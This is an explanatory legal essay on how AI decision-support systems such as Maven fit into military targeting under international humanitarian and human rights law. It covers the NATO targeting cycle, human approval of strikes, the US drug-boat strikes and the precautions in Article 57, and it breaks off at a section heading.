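# The human decision in AI-assisted military targeting under international humanitarian law

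## How an AI-assisted strike is decided

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what or whom to attack and match a weapon, or some other means, to each target. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, limits these choices. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the work that leads up to an attack, such as picking out vehicles in drone video, combining reports from many sensors and ranking possible targets. A program of this kind is a decision-support system, which gives people information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations,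 use Maven, and it helped them strike thousands of targets in rapid succession early in the US war with Iran.

Armed forces that use such systems say that a human makes the final decision to attack. The procedure around that decision depends on three legal terms. A combatant is a member of a warring party's armed forces, other than medical and religious staff, whom the enemy may attack unless that person has surrendered or is out of action through wounds or sickness. A civilian is a person who does not belong to those forces, and whom nobody may attack except while that person takes a direct part in the fighting. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This last definition follows *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military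 AI by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL.

### A planned strike

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a six-phase targeting cycle, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach much the same one. This section applies NATO's steps to a hypothetical case in which a NATO force is at war and its analysts begin to suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets.

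The cycle starts before anyone has looked at the warehouse. In the first phase, the alliance's governments approve "target sets", broad classes such as missile forces or military supply, and the force commander turns political aims into objectives. The commander's staff write these into an annex of the operation plan, along with the names of the people authorized to approve attacks. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that AI support for this phase is still mostly an aspiration, though AI-assisted wargames may indirectly shape a commander's goals.

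Target development comes next, and AI has changed this stage the most. Analysts have to establish what the warehouse is, where it is, what function it serves, why it matters to the enemy and what it looks like. Militaries have had computer programs to help with such questions since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Programmers wrote the early ones as decision trees, rule by rule. Developers now train them on large amounts of data, so that they detect patterns that nobody programmed in. Some recognise tanks, weapons or soldiers in live sensor feeds. Others analyse radar returns, phone calls, radio broadcasts and social-media posts, or combine all of these into one picture and alert the user when a condition the user has set is met.

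In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the journalist Katrina Manson for this figure. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in satellite or drone imagery, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen.

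A different kind of software scores people or sites. Blanchard and Bruun describe how it can build a list of possible targets by marking people when data on their daily movements and habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. This is much weaker evidence than a box around a truck in a picture, where an analyst can look and see whether the truck is there. To check a score, which expresses a resemblance, the analyst has to go back to the data behind it and ask whether an innocent person could show the same pattern. Wood and colleagues treat the processing of intelligence and the nomination of targets as separate uses, partly because an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. They also point out that much of the public description of these products echoes the suppliers' marketing, so any list of capabilities, including this one, is better read as a list of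 what the products are meant to do.

Once the file on the warehouse is complete, NATO requires people to validate it. Intelligence staff first check that the material is accurate. A validation board of operations, intelligence and legal staff then meets under the force commander or a delegate. The board considers whether the target serves the commander's aims, whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are accurate and credible. The legal adviser can ask for more intelligence, but the commander remains responsible for the decision. If the board validates the warehouse, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on attacking it. A hospital or a church would normally go on the no-strike list.

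Suppliers advertise large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for writing the briefings and draft reports used in such meetings. A board that relies on one may be judging a summary that no person wrote, in which errors are hard to spot because they read as fluently as the rest.

In the third phase, specialists choose the means of attack and estimate the harm to civilians. Certified analysts model how the damage would vary with the weapon, the method and the time of the attack. They might find that a smaller bomb at night would destroy the rockets and spare the staff of the workshop next door. NATO uses the American method for these estimates and describes them as an aid to the commander's judgement on proportionality (the ban on attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive to the expected military advantage), not as a replacement for it. Defense One (2026) lists matching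 munitions to targets as one of Maven's three core functions, alongside generating targets and assessing damage, and an American start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition. The ICRC worries about military AI in general but accepts that careful use of such tools could bring together public information about where civilians are and help planners find the method of attack least likely to hurt them. This depends on good data, which is rarely available in war.

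The commander decides only at this stage, after staff have ranked the nominated targets. The commander gives final approval to the prioritised list, which then serves as a formal order to the air, land or naval commands below. If the planners cannot remove the danger to civilians near the warehouse, they brief the weapon options separately so that the commander can approve or cancel that attack. For an ordinary target, though, the commander may just sign the list and rely on the validation board for all the information and checks supporting that entry.

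The attack can still be stopped after this approval. In the fifth phase, the air command writes the warehouse into its orders and a crew prepares to attack it, perhaps hours or days later. NATO tells those who carry out the attack to cancel or suspend it if they learn that the object is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Software can help by tracking the target and updating its location. It can also direct operators' attention. For example, Israel reportedly has a system that alerts them when a chosen person's phone arrives at a given place.

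In the last phase, assessment, analysts estimate the physical damage, compare the weapon's performance with the prediction, record the actual harm to civilians and recommend whether to strike again. Software can help them compare images from before and after the strike more quickly. Their recommendations are used in the next round of the targeting cycle, so a mistake in the assessment can lead to another attack.

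It is hard to identify a single decision behind an AI-assisted strike. Blanchard and Bruun describe the process leading to the use of force as a series of interdependent decisions by many people. With AI, some of those people are engineers, who determine which types of target a system can recognise long before it is used in a war.

### A target that appears in minutes

NATO's name for the process above is deliberate targeting. Its counterpart, dynamic targeting, deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The distinction concerns time and has little to do with whether the target moves. In its U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* form, the doctrine warns against that confusion expressly: planners can put most mobile targets into the normal daily orders if they know about them early enough. Mixed cases exist as well. Staff may plan an attack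 on an "on-call" target in full and then wait for the target to show itself. (Troops who have no time for either process, in close combat or self-defence, fall outside the cycle altogether.)

The most urgent cases are time-sensitive targets, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel and will drive back in before a validation board can meet. NATO prepares for these cases by having the force commander approve a matrix of target types before the operation. For each type, the matrix sets out who may approve an attack, what identification is required and how much collateral damage is acceptable. NATO's sample matrix includes a loaded Scud missile launcher. Only the force commander may approve an attack on it, and intelligence and operations staff must both contribute to the identification. The authorised collateral-damage level is 5, the highest in the American method. If the launcher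 is within range of NATO troops or key infrastructure, forces are to engage it immediately with any available asset.

With that row in place, the person on duty has a narrower job than the planners of the warehouse strike had. They have to decide whether the object on the screen is a loaded Scud launcher, whether the expected civilian harm stays within the authorised level, and whether that harm would be excessive in this case, since NATO leaves the last judgement to the commander even within the authorised limits. A mistake at this stage can still make the whole attack go wrong. If the object is actually a fuel lorry, the careful decisions already made in the matrix will speed up the attack on it.

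Software can help most at this stage because it saves minutes. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, CSIS reports, a user selects a target that the AI has detected, views the aircraft or other weapons nearby and compares them by measures such as time to strike, all on one screen. The Pentagon's AI chief, in a clip quoted by Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, described moving a detection into the targeting workflow as "left click, right click, left click". The demonstration shows that the software itself imposes very little delay. It doesn't show whether a user spent an hour checking the target before clicking or no time at all, so it is less damning than Truthdig, a critic of the system, takes it to be.

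### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Unlike the software described so far, which does not fire weapons, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored target profile, such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a military vehicle. Such weapons need not contain AI, and many are not new. Warships, for example, carry defences that detect and engage incoming missiles on their own. In a paper on autonomous weapons and IHL, the ICRC (2026) says they are now used mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision, though it sees those limits loosening.

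Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how a targeting decision takes effect. People who use an autonomous weapon decide in general terms beforehand (attack radars of this type, in this area, until this hour), and the machine selects the particular target. People who use a decision-support system select the particular target themselves. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it attacks the bus unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the passengers are harmed only if a person believes the output and acts on it, so their safety depends on whether that person can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

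Two engineering terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, no attack takes place until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. The American Patriot air-defence system can work either way. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target but leaves the operator to engage it. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the target independently, and the operator can at most intervene. Changing a setting therefore moves the same system from one category to the other, and Blanchard and Bruun conclude that any classification has to depend on how a force uses a system.

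The Patriot example also shows a limit of the phrase "in the loop". In manual mode, the software has already found and selected the target when the operator decides whether to approve the attack. The operator's approval is necessary, but we cannot tell from that alone how much they knew or how long they had to decide.

### Three ways to make the final decision

"The human makes the final decision" can describe very different acts. In the warehouse example, a commander might receive several plans, with different weapons, hours and risks to the workshop next door, and choose one or none, though whoever or whatever drew up the plans has limited the choice. An analyst might instead check the file by watching the footage, find that the only evidence for the rockets is a single informant's word, and send the target back. This takes time, skill and access to the underlying data. Or an officer might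 see one target with one high score and a request for approval, and approve it. In each case a person was in the loop, and a log that recorded only the name and time of the approval would look the same.

A commander can reasonably sign the entry for the warehouse quickly if a validation board has already spent a week on it, and deliberate targeting depends on that kind of trust. Quick approval becomes a problem when the earlier checks have become less thorough or all rely on the same output. If one system identified the warehouse, another ranked it using that identification, and a language model summarised both, the approver has three documents that agree but only one piece of evidence, the original identification.

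Researchers differ on how the software affects human judgment. Blanchard and Bruun say it is meant to relieve people of sifting more data than they can absorb, which frees them for harder thinking, but they warn that users who trust the output too readily may become passive approvers. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) draw on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 to reject the view that such systems merely assist. They argue that software involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The same program can have either effect, depending on how much time, information and freedom to refuse a force gives its people.

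Establishing that a person approved a strike is not enough without also knowing what that last step added to the earlier ones. For example, if the software had marked the wrong warehouse, could that person have noticed and stopped the attack?

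## Which rules apply in war and which in peacetime

The planners in the warehouse example could consider bombing it because NATO was at war. If analysts had found the same rockets in peacetime, the lawful response would have been to send police with a warrant, or to ask the country's government to do so. Whoever bombed the building instead might have faced trial for murder. The targeting software does not establish whether an armed conflict exists, or against whom, so a person who approves a strike has to rely on an answer from elsewhere. Governments usually take a position on this long before a target appears on a screen, and they can get it wrong.

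### When an armed conflict begins

The main rules of IHL apply once an armed conflict exists, whatever the governments involved call it. According to the ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions chose the term "armed conflict" deliberately, because a state can always deny that it is making war and describe its attack as a police action or self-defence. No central authority classifies conflicts, so each party has to judge from the facts which rules bind its forces. The ICRC also makes its own assessment, which it generally shares with the parties.

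Any use of armed force by one state against another starts an armed conflict, regardless of how long the fighting lasts or how many casualties it causes. Even a single unanswered attack is enough. The ICRC excludes force used by mistake and some clashes at sea, such as when a coast guard meets resistance while boarding a foreign trawler suspected of illegal fishing.

The threshold is higher for fighting between a state and an armed group. The leading definition comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who disputed the power of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal to try him. In 1995 the appeals judges ruled against him and defined armed conflict to include "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups". This wording appears in *Armed conflict*, a case-law page of the IRMCT, the UN body that took over the tribunal's remaining work. Courts have since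 drawn two tests from this definition.

One test is organisation. IHL binds armed groups as well as states, so a group must be able to make its members obey it. Judges look for a command structure, a headquarters, control of territory, access to weapons and training, and the ability to plan operations or negotiate a ceasefire. The other test is intensity, which judges assess by the number and duration of clashes, the weapons used, the number of people who fought, died or fled, and the extent of the destruction. No single indicator is essential. The group's motive doesn't matter, so a drug cartel could in principle be a party to an armed conflict.

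Ecuador's Constitutional Court has used these tests against its own government. In January 2024 a presidential decree declared an armed conflict with 22 criminal groups and authorised the army to "neutralize" them. The court repeatedly found that the facts met neither test, as Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, recounts in *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations* (2026). The government also could not add together the violence of the 22 groups, because they were not acting in concert.

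The Tadić judges held that once a conflict exists, IHL applies even in places where nobody is fighting. It covers all the territory of the warring states or, in an internal conflict, all the territory under a party's control.

A separate body of law, drawn largely from the UN Charter, determines whether a government was entitled to fight. It forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The ICRC keeps this law apart from IHL because IHL exists to protect the victims of a war regardless of who started it. A pilot in an invading air force who destroys an isolated ammunition depot may comply fully with IHL even though the invasion is illegal, while a pilot defending the country can still commit a war crime.

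Saul applies both bodies of law to the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The US government called the operation law enforcement, but Saul considers it an act of aggression. He also argues that it started an armed conflict between the two states and that Maduro, as the operational commander of Venezuela's forces, was therefore entitled to prisoner-of-war status.

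### Lethal force in peacetime

Human rights law starts from the individual's right to life. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, prohibits killing anyone arbitrarily. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets this in its General Comment 36 (2018) to mean that police, and soldiers doing police work, may use potentially lethal force only to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. They must first exhaust the alternatives or find them inadequate, and they must use no more force than the threat requires and direct it only at the attacker. UN principles on firearms also require a clear warning unless giving one would put someone in danger. In most cases, then, the officer has to try to arrest the suspect.

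*McCann and Others v United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995, is the leading case on lethal force based on wrong intelligence. In March 1988 British authorities believed that three members of the Irish Republican Army had come to Gibraltar to set off a car bomb. Soldiers were told that the bomb was in place and that the suspects could detonate it by pressing a button. The soldiers shot all three dead when they took the suspects' movements for an attempt to detonate it. The suspects were carrying no weapons or detonator, and their car in Gibraltar held no bomb.

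The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told, and did not find that the shooting itself violated the right to life. But they found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated that right in how it planned and controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar instead of arresting them at the border, made too little allowance for error in their own intelligence, and passed working hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties.

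That last finding applies readily to software. A system's estimate that someone is 70 per cent likely to be dangerous is a hypothesis. If an intermediary passes it to the shooter as "confirmed", the state may have broken the law even if the shooter acted in good faith.

### How the two bodies of law combine

Human rights law continues to apply during a war, as the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court added that in combat, IHL determines which killings are arbitrary. General Comment 36 similarly states that killing that complies with IHL is in general not arbitrary, and that the two bodies of law complement each other. An infantry unit attacking an enemy position therefore does not have to warn the enemy or offer a chance to surrender before it fires. When the same unit faces a crowd stealing flour from a warehouse, it is policing, and the stricter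 rules of human rights law apply even though the war continues.

Governments and courts disagree about how far human rights duties extend abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state must respect the right to life of anyone whom its military activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The United States has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires a state to protect only people within that state's territory. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention on Human Rights largely did not apply to the active phase of the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, but in 2025 it held Russia responsible under the convention for its military attacks in Ukraine.

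Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers may kill an enemy fighter whom they could safely capture. In guidance issued in 2009, the ICRC said that soldiers should use no more force than is actually necessary in the circumstances, which can rule out killing when capture would serve equally well. Many military lawyers reject this. They argue that IHL permits attacks on fighters at any time until they surrender or are out of action, and that soldiers cannot be expected to run extra risks for the enemy's benefit. Israel's Supreme Court had taken a position similar to the ICRC's in 2006, when it ruled that forces should arrest rather than kill a civilian who takes part in hostilities, if arrest is feasible.

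Human rights law also covers matters that the rules of attack barely address, including the personal data the software uses. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to keep data gathered in violation of human rights out of any system that contributes to the use of force. This matters because a military database may contain data from years of surveillance that began in peacetime.

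### The same flag in war and in peacetime

Suppose a program combines phone records, travel patterns and known contacts and flags a man as a member of an armed group. An official sees his name, his address and a high score.

In the wartime version, the official's state is fighting that group, and both tests for an armed conflict are met. The official may treat the flag as a target nomination, a proposal to consider the man for attack. The official then establishes what the man does for the group. If his continuing role is to fight, the army may attack him even while he is asleep at home and threatens nobody, provided that the attack also satisfies the rules on proportionality and precautions. If he cooks for the fighters or keeps their accounts, the ICRC regards him as a civilian, though the United States defines membership more broadly. The phone records might look the same in both cases,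 so the official needs other evidence of the man's role and, if doubt remains, has to treat him as a civilian.

In the peacetime version there is no armed conflict, and membership of the group is at most a crime. The official may open an investigation, ask a judge for permission to tap the man's phone, or have police question him. If other evidence supports the flag, the police may arrest him. Nobody may kill him because of the flag, even if it is correct. A police officer may shoot only if the man is about to kill or seriously injure someone and less force will not stop him. A score calculated from last month's phone calls cannot show that.

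The consequences of a mistake differ just as much. In a region with a million adults, 1,000 of whom belong to the group, a program that flagged 90 per cent of members and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 members and 9,990 other people. Only about one flagged person in twelve would be a member. Police who used the list to decide whose records to examine would waste a lot of time and intrude on thousands of innocent people. If an army used it as a list of targets and approvers merely confirmed the score, the army would kill about eleven people outside the group for every member.

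When an AI system flags a man as a possible target, the official reviewing the flag may see the same screen in war and in peacetime. In war, the official has to check that the flag is correct, because the man can be a lawful target if it is. In peacetime, a correct flag is not enough, and the official has to consider what the man is doing at that moment.

### The dispute over the drug boats

Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking boats that it accuses of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. In the first year it reportedly struck 68 vessels and killed at least 223 people (Saul, 2026, *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea*). By the strike of November 30, 2026, the death toll had reached at least 246 (CBS News, *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*). The dispute is mainly about which body of law governs these killings.

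The US government maintains that it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Lawfare reports that, according to the administration's notice to Congress, President Trump determined that the cartels are "nonstate armed groups" whose actions amount to an armed attack on the United States. In that notice, the U.S. government (2025) described a strike on September 15, 2025 on an unflagged vessel that intelligence agencies had linked to a designated terrorist organisation. It called the three or so dead "unlawful combatants" and argued that the drugs could ultimately have killed Americans. If this classification is right, the crew's conduct at the moment of attack matters much less. *Trump 'determined' the US is now in a war with drug cartels* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, points out that in an armed conflict a country may kill enemy fighters even when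 they pose no threat.

Precedent gives the position some support. An armed conflict can exist whatever a group's motive, and the United States has fought a non-state enemy across borders before. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the conflict with al-Qaeda the closest analogy. But al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, and Congress then authorised the use of force.

Saul rejects the classification on grounds of both intensity and organisation. He argues that the cartels are not using military violence against the United States, so there is nothing to apply the intensity test to. In his view, overdose deaths do not count because they result from later decisions by dealers and users. American firepower alone does not meet the test either, because the test requires fighting between two sides. He also finds that the cartels lack most signs of military organisation. Just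 Security, a law and policy journal, likewise calls the armed-conflict justification groundless.

Saul adds that even if a conflict did exist, smuggling would not make the crew lawful targets. He argues that selling drugs to fund a group has no direct causal link to military harm, so it does not count as taking a direct part in hostilities. In its memorandum on the capture of Maduro, the Justice Department instead counted "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as direct participation, but Just Security notes that it cited no authority for this claim.

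Chatham House's *Attacks on ‘drug boats’ are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025) rejects the self-defence argument for related reasons. A state that invokes self-defence has to show that an assailant is about to launch something like a military assault, and calling the smugglers terrorists does not show that. Even a valid claim of self-defence would justify going to war but would not by itself make the people on the boat lawful targets.

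Under the peacetime law of the sea, the crew of a patrol ship must first signal a suspect vessel to stop, and may then fire across its bows. They may use force against the vessel only as a last resort, and must make every effort to protect life. Saul cites a remark by the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, indicating that American forces could have intercepted the boats but chose to destroy them as a deterrent. If so, the strikes fail the peacetime standard regardless of what the boats carried.

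Judging by what the administration has published, the critics have a much stronger case, because the government has not shown the kind of fighting that the Tadić tests require. Just Security observed that when the government released its memorandum on Venezuela, it had still not released its legal opinion on the boats. After the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held a hearing in March 2026, the State Department replied, in a statement carried by Caribbean News Global, that the commission lacked competence because the strikes concern IHL, "not human rights law". The classification thus affects both whether a killing was lawful and which institutions can review it.

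Which rules apply also affects what good intelligence can justify. After the November strike, US Southern Command said "confirmed intelligence" showed that the boat was involved in trafficking, but it published no evidence. On the government's theory, the strike's legality depends mostly on whether the identification was accurate. Under human rights law, the strike would be an unlawful killing even if the identification were perfect.

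One incident is difficult to defend under either body of law. A source told CBS News that in the first attack, in September 2025, two survivors were trying to climb back onto the boat when American forces hit it again. Human rights law forbids killing people who threaten nobody, and IHL forbids attacks on the shipwrecked. The Defense Department has insisted that the two may still have been in the fight.

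### What IHL requires before a war starts

Some IHL duties apply in peacetime because a state cannot meet them if it waits until fighting begins. Parties to the Geneva Conventions undertake to respect the rules "in all circumstances", and other treaties forbid states that join them to stockpile certain weapons, such as chemical weapons. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of attacks, obliges its parties to train their forces in IHL during peacetime and to make legal advisers available to commanders. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but the ICRC regards both duties as customary law that binds all states.

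Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out weapons reviews under its own policy. No rule requires a state to publish the results, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether it reviewed a particular system.

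An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review, but lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system, which fires nothing, needs one. Those who would exempt it argue that reviews traditionally cover things that injure people or destroy property. A 2011 US Air Force instruction defined weapons that way and excluded even the aircraft that carry them. They also argue that a list of suggested targets harms nobody until a commander acts on it, and that the commander must then apply the rules on attacks anyway. If everything that informs an attack needed a review, they say, lawyers would have to examine maps, radios and spreadsheets too.

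The argument for including targeting programs in legal review starts from the words "means or method", which would add little if the drafters had meant only weapons. A change of bomb fuse would be reviewed, and a program that selects people for attack has more influence on who dies. Review also matters in practice because a commander approving a strike has no means of measuring the program's error rate. Human Rights Watch describes legal review as one important way to find out how a system will behave before anyone relies on it, and warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it.

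The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, at least for software that identifies or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm. Unlike a map, such software can propose whom to kill. The review would rarely end in a ban, since most such programs are neither lawful nor unlawful in themselves. It could set conditions, for instance that analysts use a program trained on desert imagery only in deserts, or never treat its score as proof of membership in a group. Developers also retrain these systems, so a review of last year's version may reveal little about the one now in service. States that favour the narrower reading can still carry out such reviews voluntarily.

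Human rights law also imposes a duty that applies even in peacetime. Under General Comment 36, states must consider the effect on the right to life whenever they develop or acquire weapons, means or methods of warfare.

### The EU's rules for civilian AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains much more detailed requirements for human oversight than any treaty on war, but it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The legislators' stated reasons include that member states are responsible for their own national security and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

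For civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some hiring tools, developers must make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking), disregard its output and stop it. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which includes software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, they can exempt police and border authorities from it.

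These duties are not yet in force because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as biometric identification now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028.

An army in the EU could therefore use face-matching software to nominate a person for attack without the two-person check, though IHL would still require the army to verify the target. If a police force used the same software in a criminal investigation, the military exemption would not apply.

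## What the law of war asks of the person who approves an attack

Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977) sets out most of the legal duties of an officer who approves an attack. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so its duties apply to the staff who prepare a target file as well as the officer who signs it. Together they must establish that the target is a military objective, deal with any doubt, verify the facts, choose the means that will hurt the fewest civilians, and decide whether the remaining harm would be excessive. If the facts change before the weapon lands, someone must call off the attack.

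Customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it, also binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States, Israel and Turkey. The ICRC counts distinction, proportionality and the main precautions among these rules, both in wars between states and in civil wars. The United States accepts many of these rules but interprets some differently, notably those on military objectives and on doubt about whether a target is civilian.

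### Military objectives and doubt

Under Article 52, an object can qualify as a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a mountain pass may qualify by its location. A school can qualify by its use if troops fire from it, and it normally regains its protection when they leave. The test depends on the circumstances at the time, so a label that was correct when assigned may later be wrong.

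The United States also counts as military objectives some objects that merely sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil that an armed group sells to pay for its fighting. Many other states and lawyers consider that connection too remote. An ally that received an American target list would therefore have to check the legal category of each entry as well as its coordinates.

Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Under Article 52, if they doubt whether the enemy is using a house, a school, a place of worship or another normally civilian object for military action, they must presume that it is not. Neither article states how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt were enough, hardly any attack on a hidden enemy would be lawful, since intelligence is never complete. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it would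 apply the presumption only where substantial doubt remained after commanders had assessed the information reasonably available to them.

The Pentagon used to reject the presumption. Its 2015 Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained none, as Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) notes. The Pentagon argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military targets away from civilians. The old text still prohibited attacks that rested on merely hypothetical or speculative ideas about a target, according to Articles of War.

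On July 31, 2023, the Pentagon reversed its position and revised its manual to describe a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, explained the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The department also stressed that commanders may still act on good-faith assessments of the information they have at the time.

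Some of the lawyers who have to apply the new text dislike it. One complained in Articles of War that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that an adviser cannot tell a commander what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also found the changes significant but confusing to put into practice. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the treaty, which 174 states have joined without agreeing on a percentage. Targeting software makes this lack of an agreed figure more awkward because it shows a percentage next to each target, and busy staff may be tempted to treat a round number as the legal threshold.

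### What "everything feasible" means

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), planners and approvers must "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking a military objective. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers this duty likely to be customary law in every type of armed conflict. The duty covers a target's identity as well as its legal status. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for another building, an error about identity rather than legal status. If the duty covered only legal status, Wolf argues, careless identification could undo the careful legal work before it.

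Wolf applies the duty to every stage at which an AI system could lead a force to attack the wrong person. Commanders first decide which class of people or objects they may lawfully attack. Someone then chooses a human or AI-assisted method of finding members of that class and picks the features to look for. The system or an analyst sorts people into targets and non-targets, and finally someone locates the right individual. An officer who checks the last step perfectly can still approve an unlawful attack if the engineers chose features that many innocent people share.

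The word "feasible" limits the duty. It is usually defined as "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this as weighing the civilians a check would save against its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or targets that escape. Suppose a better choice of features would halve the number of wrong nominations but slow the system down. The change would prevent one error in every ten nominations if two in ten are wrong, but only one in every two hundred if one in a hundred is wrong. A force might therefore have to accept the delay for the less accurate system, but could lawfully refuse it for the more accurate one.

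A reader could take the word "everything" to require more than this. Wolf does not claim that the two sides of the comparison have to balance exactly, and the treaty gives no method for weighing an hour's delay against a life. Using a method that cannot sufficiently distinguish fighters from civilians may also amount to an indiscriminate attack, which Article 51 prohibits however great the military disadvantage of the alternatives. The lack of a feasible check does not give permission to fire either. If the drone that could settle the matter is unavailable, the approver is still in doubt, and the presumption of civilian status still applies.

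Which precautions are feasible also depends on the means a force maintains. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the Pentagon's "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm to civilians, and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. A commander who has lost such a team can carry out fewer checks. But Article 57 separately requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and a government that dismantles its safeguards will find it hard to show that it took such care.

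### Limiting civilian harm and weighing what remains

Even when the target is certain, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires planners to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. This duty is separate from proportionality. Suppose a large bomb would probably kill six civilians and a smaller one would kill one, with the same military result and no added risk to the attacker. Choosing the large bomb would be unlawful even if six deaths would not be excessive. Under Article 57(3), a commander who can gain a similar military advantage from any of several targets must attack the one likely to endanger civilians least. The attacker must also give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

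Proportionality applies to the civilian harm that remains. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibit an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Harm to enemy soldiers does not count as civilian harm. Civilians still count if the enemy has unlawfully placed its headquarters beneath their homes, because Article 51(8) keeps the attacker's duties in force whatever the enemy does.

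Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A destroyed radar, a day's delay to an enemy advance or the safety of a convoy can't be converted into a number of lives. Lawyers generally describe "excessive" as a significant imbalance between harm and advantage, which helps in extreme cases. Killing an apartment block's residents to destroy one parked jeep is excessive, while killing one civilian to stop a missile battery that is about to hit a city is probably not. In cases between these, the approver has to make a judgement and be able to defend it.

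The duties continue after approval. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, and NATO tells its crews to do the same. The article does not limit this duty to planners, so it also applies to a pilot or drone operator who can still stop the weapon. A targeting system can help if it shows the crew that a bus has pulled up outside the target building, but a system that only tracks the target will stay aimed at the building while people get off the bus.

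### The reasonable commander

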